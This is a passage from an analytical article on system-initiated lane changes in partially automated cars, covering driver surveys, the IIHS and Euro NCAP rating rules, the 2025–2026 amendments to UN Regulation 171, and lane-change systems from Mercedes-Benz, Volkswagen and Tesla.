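Demand for hands-free motorway driving has risen since then. The market research firm AutoPacific surveyed nearly 18,000 people who planned to buy a new car within three years. Kelley Blue Book's *In a major change car shoppers now want hands free driving* reports that 43 per cent wanted the feature, which tied for first place after missing the top ten a year earlier. AutoConnectedCar's *New Car Buyers Want Self-Driving, ADAS Features & FADs* (2025) also lists lane-change assist among the most wanted options.

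The 43 per cent isn't comparable with the 27 per cent in the IIHS survey, because AutoPacific surveyed only prospective new-car buyers and asked which features they wanted, not whether they preferred hands-on or hands-free. The rise across AutoPacific's surveys is better evidence of a change. But a buyer who wants hands-free driving can still want the final say over lane changes, and BMW offered both by letting drivers approve a lane change with a glance.

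### Owners are more relaxed

In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) got rather different answers from 1,260 owners of partially automated Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars, surveyed between August 2023 and March 2024. Depending on the make, 66 to 76 per cent preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and 13 to 18 per cent preferred to be involved in steering. Between 85 and 92 per cent said they would buy or lease another car with the same system.

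These answers don't contradict the 2022 survey, because the question was about steering in general, not about who should decide to change lanes. The sample also leaned towards satisfied users. The researchers turned away 179 people who rarely or never drove with their system on, and they couldn't recruit anyone who had disliked it enough to sell the car.

Experience may also change people's minds. Participants in Dillmann's simulator study were most satisfied with system-initiated lane changes after trying the alternatives, though they were using Level 3 automation. Researchers would have to question the same people before they bought the car and again months later to find out whether experience or self-selection explains the owners' attitude.

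Owners who thought they steered better than their system were more likely to want to be involved than owners who thought the system steered better. If drivers feel the same way about lane changes, fewer of them will want to approve each one as the software improves.

Drivers can be comfortable with a system without supervising it. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 regular users of Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Users of all three said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving with the system on than when driving unassisted.

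There is little survey evidence on unwanted lane changes. In a 2023 survey of people who use partial automation, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, at most 16 per cent agreed that their car typically starts to change lanes and then turns back halfway. That is reassuring about routine behaviour, but even one unwanted lane change a year can be alarming. In the same survey, 76 per cent said they switch the system off when they don't trust it. No owner survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often a car's lane changes surprise its driver.

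### Small differences in design

The 1,260-owner survey mainly covered what happens when the driver steers within the lane. Ford's and Nissan's systems kept lane centring on, while Tesla's and GM's switched it off. Mueller and colleagues showed owners three videos filmed from a car of their own make in the left lane of a Virginia motorway. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer that were hugging the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer first weaved in and out of their lane.

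The relative difference of 40 to 48 per cent between the two groups in keeping their hands off the wheel came from the second and third videos, and was small in absolute terms. In the third video, 9 per cent of Tesla owners and 11 per cent of GM owners said they would keep their hands off the wheel, compared with 7 per cent of Ford owners and 3 per cent of Nissan owners. The absolute difference was larger for steering. A third of Tesla and GM owners said they would move to one side of the lane to give the trailer room, compared with 44 per cent of Ford owners and 41 per cent of Nissan owners.

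Most owners of every make believed that their system stayed on while they steered, but the Tesla and GM owners who believed this were wrong. If the design influences drivers' habits, it does so without their understanding it. In the IIHS account of the study, Mueller suggests that drivers steer less because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again".

The researchers adjusted for how often owners usually drove hands-free. For steering, they also adjusted for what owners would do without the system. But owners answered the survey after watching a video, and it recorded only what they said they would do, not what they did on the road.

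The survey did not study lane-change modes, and it left out Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. But if drivers avoid small corrections because reactivating the system is a bother, they might also avoid stopping a lane change. The owners' answers about overtaking the weaving trailer are suggestive evidence of this.

| Would stay behind the weaving trailer | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
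|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the system on | 7% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Driving without it | 12% | 11% | 11% | 19% |

In every group, fewer owners would have stayed behind with the system on. Staying behind would have meant pressing the brake, which switches off all four systems. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the two questions had slightly different answer options. Still, some owners apparently would let the car finish overtaking when they would not have chosen to overtake themselves. This reluctance to intervene could matter a great deal when the system initiates the lane change.

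### Five demerits from IIHS

In 2020, IIHS researchers recommended against enabling automatic lane changes (*Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, 2020). By March 2024, when IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation, it accepted automatic lane changes as long as the driver initiated or confirmed each one. This requirement is meant to keep drivers involved in decisions (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

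IIHS rates lane changes without driving the car. Under its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), staff check the owner's manual or ask the manufacturer whether the system can change lanes without the driver's input or confirmation. A system that can is rated poor for lane changes, and any other system is rated good, even if it cannot change lanes at all. The rating therefore doesn't measure how well the car judges gaps or whether drivers look before they approve a lane change.

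To count as input or confirmation, the driver's action has to be deliberate, specific to the manoeuvre and impossible to confuse with normal driving. The protocol's examples are using the indicator, pressing a button and turning to glance over the shoulder. BMW's mirror glance would be hard to classify because it can be a routine check, although a look over the shoulder can be one too. IIHS gave the 2023–24 BMW X1 a good rating for lane changes but has not rated the 5 Series with approval by glance.

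The overall rating depends on how many demerits a system receives, out of a maximum of 160. Up to 50 are for safety features, such as allowing use without a seat belt, and up to 30 each are for driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures. Lane changes can add only five. Since a good overall rating allows up to nine, a system that starts its own lane changes could still be rated good. This appears to conflict with IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, which lists initiation or confirmation by the driver among the requirements for a good rating.

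The latest published ratings still appear to be from 2024, when IIHS assessed 14 systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Only GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta) received a poor rating for lane changes.

| System | Lane changes | Total demerits and overall rating | With the opposite lane-change rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Good | 21, acceptable | 26, acceptable |
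| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Good | 45, marginal | 50, poor |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | 46, marginal | 41, marginal |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | 110, poor | 105, poor |

GM and Tesla would not have improved their overall ratings by asking the driver first. The Nissan would have dropped to poor if it had started lane changes by itself, but only because it was already close to the cutoff. The Tesla result is dated because the tested software preceded a December 2023 recall.

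IIHS's treatment of Super Cruise shows that its rule is a precaution. Drivers in the ten-day road study checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulders during nearly every lane change, including those the car started, but IIHS gives no credit for that. IIHS rated Super Cruise good for attention reminders and poor for driver monitoring, which includes tests with the camera or the driver's face covered.

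### Credit without a penalty from Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) defines lane change assist as a function that the driver initiates, or that the system proposes and the driver confirms. A car with this function earns one of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, without a test of how well the function works. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which sets out a separate grading of assisted driving, gives the same function six of the 100 points for vehicle assistance.

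Requested and confirmed lane changes therefore count equally, and system-initiated ones fall outside the definition. A car that offered only system-initiated lane changes would earn no points for them, but one that also offered requested lane changes would get full credit.

The six points may not count, because Euro NCAP caps the score for assistance at the score for driver engagement. Suppose a car scores 80 for assistance, including the six points for lane changes. With an engagement score of 85, the lane-change function raises its result from 74 to 80, but with an engagement score of 70, the result is 70 with or without the function. The cap gives manufacturers a reason to improve driver monitoring and controls before adding more automation.

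Letting the driver steer can earn more credit, with up to 20 engagement points depending on how the system responds when the driver steers without indicating. Lane centring has to stay on while the driver swerves within the lane. If the driver changes lanes by hand, it has to give way and then resume automatically in the new lane. Automatic resumption would remove one inconvenience of changing lanes manually or correcting a lane change the car has begun.

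A further five points depend on steering effort, and a system gets all five if the driver can override it with 2.5 newton metres of torque or less. On a steering wheel 37 centimetres across, that is about 14 newtons at the rim, just over a quarter of the 50 newtons that UN rules allow.

Euro NCAP rewards one kind of system-initiated lane change, made when the driver has become unresponsive. A car that moves towards the slowest lane before stopping earns three or four extra points, and one that reaches the emergency lane earns five.

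### When asking becomes a nuisance

Drivers complain about warning sounds. CompleteCar's *Euro NCAP to change how it rates electronic safety aids* expresses hope that the 2026 rules will mean fewer "annoying beeps". Euro NCAP specifies that the sound announcing a drop in assistance must not startle or annoy the driver.

Requiring confirmation gives drivers more prompts to answer. At the rate Tesla reported in 2019, one lane change every seven miles, a driver doing 70 mph would receive a proposal about every six minutes, or 30 on a three-hour journey. If the driver agreed with 28 of them, a confirmed system would require 28 approvals, while a system-initiated one would require only two cancellations. System-initiated changes are therefore more convenient for an attentive owner who trusts the car's choices, but they remove the protection that confirmation offers an inattentive one.

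Manufacturers could let owners turn confirmation off, as Tesla did in 2019. IIHS would still give such a car a poor rating for lane changes, because the rule covers what the system can do, whatever its default setting. Owners who turned confirmation off might include careful drivers tired of the prompts, but also drivers like those who told IIHS they would use hands-free steering to do other things.

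## The 2026 decision to allow system-initiated lane changes in UN rules

In Europe, whether a car may change lanes without the driver requesting or confirming it depends first on UN rules. The countries in UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations have allowed this in two steps. The 01 series of amendments to Regulation 171, binding since September 2025, permits system-initiated lane changes on motorways if the system's prompts to hold the wheel remain active. The 02 series, which the forum adopted in June 2026, extends them to other roads and, on motorways, to hands-off driving. It should take effect in January 2027.

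The working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) endorsed the second step less than four months after the first became binding. At that meeting, China and Norway asked what evidence there was that the earlier versions were safe.

### From a blank paragraph to city streets

Carmakers had wanted this for years. A presentation by Bocharov (2021) lists system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-off driving among the industry's main requests for new UN rules.

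The UN task force on driver assistance worked in phases, each adding new functions. The first phase produced the original Regulation 171, which left the conditions for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. However, according to its introduction, some systems "may be able to initiate driving manoeuvres" (as reproduced by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), which a manufacturer could have taken as permission.

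In March 2024, the electric-transport association AVERE proposed provisions to fill the blank, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* (2024). At the task force's meeting that month, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit road-safety group, presented a paper on the risks. ETSC (2024) told the European Commission in a letter that the members could not yet agree on hands-free driving either. A formal proposal covering both subjects followed nine months later and became the 01 series.

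The forum then voted in November 2025 to delete the references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original version of the regulation, because the task force had never proposed approving them under that version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 41 of the 61 countries applying the regulation were present, and all 41 voted in favour. A supplement to the 01 series passed by the same margin. It gives national authorities guidance on exchanging incident reports through a shared database.

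By then the third phase was nearly finished. GRVA endorsed the draft 02 series in January 2026, and the countries bound by the UN rules adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) says the car may now begin manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on everywhere else, including in cities.

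| Version of Regulation 171 | In force | System-initiated lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 September 2024 | Conditions left blank, then references deleted |
| 01 series | 26 September 2025 | On motorways, with hands-on requests in operation |
| 02 series | Expected January 2027 | Hands-off on motorways, hands-on on all roads |

The January date comes from Mercedes-Benz, as reported in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026). The date fits the UN's procedure, which gives countries six months to object after formal notification.

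The forum was also due to vote in November 2026 on supplements to the two older versions. The proposal for the 01 series would have let cars skip hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. It also covered how to test software, such as a neural network, that doesn't follow written rules and so may not respond the same way each time. At GRVA's May meeting, China's expert objected that "highway-like" did not fit China's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what the safety benefit would be. France's expert replied that the idea was meant only for the 02 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GRVA amended the text before sending it on, so the "highway-like" provision may not have survived. The result of the vote does not appear to be public yet.

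### The industry's case

The argument for system-initiated lane changes starts from human error. Bocharov's list of the main contributors to crashes includes wrong judgement, human limitations, short following distances and drivers who stop paying attention. Continuous assistance is supposed to counter these and reduce the driver's workload. In the regulation's introduction, UNECE (2024) also describes partial automation as reducing workload, as well as increasing comfort.

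The most persuasive argument for system-initiated lane changes is that software can choose a better moment. The critical distance partly supports this, because a car that pulls out early needs a smaller gap than one that has already slowed down behind a lorry. Software can plan the overtaking from far back every time, while a driver may notice the lorry late or take too long to answer a proposal.

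The driver-confirmed mode already provides most of this benefit, though, because the car still finds the reason to change lanes and picks the moment. Removing the approval step helps only when the driver would have answered late or not at all. A driver who doesn't answer may be content to stay behind the lorry or may not be paying attention, and it isn't obvious that the car should change lanes in either case.

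The two modes differ more clearly in workload, since an attentive driver who agrees with most proposals has far fewer actions to take if the car changes lanes without asking. But it is uncertain how much driver-assist systems reduce workload. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, ETSC's automation specialist, Mütze (2024), acknowledges that earlier research found a reduction except in critical situations, where workload was higher, but adds that more recent research found no clear difference between manual and assisted driving.

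Driver monitoring is the industry's answer to the worry that drivers will stop supervising. A camera detects when a driver starts treating the car as self-driving, and the car warns the driver. CLEPA, which represents Europe's parts suppliers and helped develop Regulation 171, stresses that the driver remains fully responsible for watching the surroundings and the system. CLEPA and OICA, the international carmakers' association, also gave the task force papers on driver monitoring and the results of an industry study of hands-off driving.

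The VDA research found no loss of attention with hands-off systems, but ETSC pointed out two weaknesses in its letter to the Commission. A safety co-driver sat in the car during the road observations, which would discourage drivers from picking up a phone. The study also didn't compare hands-off and hands-on systems with equally good monitoring, so it could not isolate the effect of taking hands off the wheel. The Super Cruise study avoids the first problem because drivers had the cars to themselves for ten days, but it covered only twelve people.

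### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Mütze describes partial automation as a flawed system whose fixes are also flawed. The system cannot handle everything, so the driver has to supervise it. People are bad at supervising machines for long periods, so a camera has to check the driver. The camera can detect where the driver is looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

Mütze quotes IIHS research on drivers who watch a hazard develop but do not act because they wrongly believe the car can deal with it. Their gaze measurements would all be normal, so a stricter limit on looking away would not help in such cases. ETSC nevertheless wants a stricter limit. It considers five seconds two and a half times too long, and a car at 130 km/h covers 180 metres in that time.

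Better software makes over-reliance worse. Mütze discusses a study of Tesla drivers who did not appear to over-rely on Autopilot, apparently because it made enough mistakes to keep them alert. Improving the software removes those mistakes, and no regulator could require a system to keep making them.

ETSC also doubts that there is any safety benefit to offset these risks. Mütze quotes IIHS president David Harkey, who called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Mütze argues that any benefit of an automatic lane change would also come from a Level 3 system, which the human does not have to supervise. The forum adopted a separate regulation on automated driving at the same June session.

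This argument is a good reply to the claim that system-initiated lane changes need Level 2, but a weaker reason for banning them at Level 2. A Level 3 car is much harder to build because it must cope with everything it meets within its limits. A ban would therefore leave many buyers with ordinary partial automation for years, rather than a Level 3 car.

ETSC accepts system-initiated lane changes in emergencies, such as when a car steers to the hard shoulder because the driver has become unresponsive. For routine lane changes, it wants regulators to apply the precautionary principle, under which a possibly harmful policy should wait until scientists agree that it is safe. Manufacturers would have to prove that these lane changes are safe.

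In a statement that Mütze reproduces, an IIHS scientist argued more modestly that researchers still disagree about whether these manoeuvres raise crash risk, and that nobody knows which safeguards would keep the driver sufficiently involved. IIHS therefore chose to limit what the system may do. The usual objection that precaution prevents researchers from collecting the missing evidence is weaker here, because even without any change in the UN rules they could study the cars that American owners have been using for years.

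### What China and Norway asked

At GRVA's January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked why the regulation changed so often and whether there was evidence that the earlier series had been safe enough. The representative also asked whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys, or collected feedback, before adopting the amendments. Norway's representative asked something similar. The task force chair, from Russia, replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in earlier versions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA's chair expected the regulation, like any other, to improve safety and would welcome data from every delegation.

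The task force chair's reply explains the frequent amendments, but it doesn't answer the question about evidence. An older version can have no known deficiencies because it works well, or because few cars have used it and nobody has checked.

The timetable left little opportunity to check how system-initiated lane changes performed under the 01 series. That series became binding on 26 September 2025, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a draft of the 02 series dated 7 November, six weeks later. Manufacturers have to report on their systems once a year, so no annual report on a car approved under the 01 series was due by then. Experience with the original version would not have helped, since that version provided only for driver-requested and driver-confirmed lane changes.

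The task force could draw on studies of driver monitoring, vehicle controllability and drivers' reactions, which the European Commission and its Joint Research Centre presented during 2025. Such studies can help set a time limit or a steering force, but they cannot replace a record of what owners do after months with a car that rarely needs their input. Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK had asked for experience from existing systems as early as January 2025.

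Norway was also concerned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring partial automation too close to automated driving. It welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in the 02 series but therefore had reservations about the rest. It had been raising the issue since at least October 2023, when its roads administration gave the task force a paper on how much automation is safe at Level 2.

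On a motorway, a car that follows the 02 series can hold its lane, decide to overtake and change lanes while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A Level 3 car with a lane-change function would feel much the same to the driver, but only the Level 3 car allows the driver to stop watching the road. People already confuse the two. ETSC's letter cites an IIHS survey in which 53 per cent of regular users of one American system and 42 per cent of regular users of another were comfortable treating it as self-driving. Stronger monitoring can make those drivers watch the road, but it doesn't correct their belief that the car is driving itself.

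GRVA endorsed the draft at the same meeting despite Norway's reservations. Its task force has since paused before a fourth phase and asked for feedback on how the existing provisions work in practice.

### Mercedes-Benz takes its hands-on rule off the motorway

Before the forum adopted the 02 series, Mercedes-Benz already had cars in Europe that started lane changes on their own. Its Automatic Lane Change works between 80 and 140 km/h and needs no driver input, according to Just Auto's *Mercedes to introduce automatic lane change in Europe*. AutoFutures reports that Mercedes offered the feature in 33 European countries, on 15 models, and as an update for about 200,000 cars already delivered.

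Mercedes was fairly careful with this function. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, a condition Mercedes chose because they remain responsible during the lane change, according to a company announcement carried by Auto Innovations. The road must also have a speed limit, which avoids the weakness of the UN gap calculation on unrestricted German motorways. When CAR magazine tested an E-Class in Germany for *Driving made smarter?*, the car sounded a chime and lit up an icon as it switched on the indicator, although UN rules require no such sound.

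None of these accounts gives the legal basis. Regulation 79 requires a command from the driver, so Mercedes probably needed an exemption. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology, and Ford and BMW used this route for hands-off driving in 2024. ETSC objected then that exemptions settle policy case by case, before countries have finished discussing it at the UN. It has also complained of secrecy. The Commission granted an earlier exemption without naming the car, and in *‘Safety concerns’ over mystery exemption to EU safety rules* ETSC could only guess that it was for a Mercedes lane-change system. Cars with Automatic Lane Change may be the largest European source of experience with system-initiated lane changes, but if authorities approved the system outside Regulation 171, that regulation's reporting duties don't cover them.

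In November 2026, Mercedes announced a successor, Proactive Lane Change Assist, which starts lane changes to overtake a slower vehicle or to reach the correct lane for an exit (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). The driver must be ready to take over at all times. Mercedes plans to introduce it in Germany at the end of 2026, along with Hands-free Assist, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Owners of suitably equipped cars will be able to add the functions later (Salisbury, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz unveils hands-free driving*).

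The two functions might not work together at first. Until the 02 series takes effect, Regulation 171 forbids a car from starting a lane change while it is withholding hands-on requests. A driver in December 2026 would therefore have to hold the wheel for each lane change, unless Mercedes has an exemption. When the new rules apply, Mercedes could drop the condition it once justified by the driver's responsibility, even though the driver will be just as responsible as before.

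A third system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, supports the driver along the whole navigation route, including lane changes, junctions and traffic lights in cities. On 20 November, Mercedes announced that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved it under Regulation 171, the first such German approval for a system that covers the entire journey. Ashby does not say which version of the regulation the approval used. The 01 series would not allow the car to start lane changes itself in a city, so the full system seems to depend on the 02 series. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich can try it from December, and the general launch in Germany should follow in the first half of 2027.

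In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco found that the system mostly handled lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks well, though it took one right turn quickly enough to make a cyclist swerve slightly. La Rocco also counts having to check the mirrors less often among the system's comforts. This is one journalist's impression, but checking the mirrors is a habit that the rules for system-initiated lane changes are supposed to preserve.

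EU member states could vote on 15 December 2026 on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The vote would take place in the committee that handled the hands-off exemptions in 2024.

### Volkswagen still waits for the indicator

An update to Travel Assist, Volkswagen's partial automation system, lets several 2027 models in the United States make driver-requested lane changes. Despite its title, Carscoops' *Your New VW Can Change Lanes On Its Own Like A Tesla* reports that the driver has to switch on the indicator at more than 45 mph before the car checks for traffic and steers across. Automotive Addicts' *2027 Volkswagen models get smarter IQ Drive tech* correctly calls this driver-initiated. Volkswagen's own web page, *Semi-automated driving assistance Travel Assist with swarm data*, also offers help with lane changes "on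 request".

Volkswagen is also developing Travel Assist 3.0, which uses data from other cars to drive more like a person (Tessier, 2026, *Volkswagen Travel Assist 3.0 imite la conduite humaine*). Smoother steering does not indicate whether the driver or the system will start lane changes, and Volkswagen does not seem to have announced a system that starts them itself.

In the American version, if there is traffic alongside, the car can hold the request for up to 12 seconds and change lanes once the space clears. European rules would restrict this. In 12 seconds, a vehicle travelling 20 km/h faster gains 67 metres, so the traffic may have changed since the driver checked the mirror before indicating, and the timing of the lane change may surprise them. Under Regulation 79, a request is cancelled if the crossing has not begun within five seconds. Under Regulation 171, the car may take longer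 than seven seconds only where national traffic rules permit it.

### Approval first, or investigation afterwards

The United States does not apply these UN rules. Manufacturers there certify their own cars without an approval test for lane changes, and regulators intervene if problems emerge. Mercedes can therefore combine the two functions there without waiting for the 02 series. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a hands-free system that will change lanes and overtake on its own on approved roads at up to 85 mph. Selected customers in California will get early access in December 2026, and the rest of the country will follow in spring 2027.

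ETSC sees an advantage in the American system, where manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls. Europe checks more before a car goes on sale, but the EU has no central agency doing the same work as NHTSA and is, in ETSC's words, "driving blind". The database guidance of November 2025 helps a little by showing national authorities how to share incident reports. American reporting also has gaps, as the blacked-out Tesla narratives showed, but it has produced investigations that outsiders can follow.

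China does not belong to the agreement under which countries recognise each other's UN approvals, so the 02 series does not bind it either. In January 2026, it was still developing a national standard for these systems and was watching Regulation 171 closely as a model, so it had a practical reason to ask whether the earlier versions had worked. Mercedes has offered MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO in China since it launched the new CLA there.
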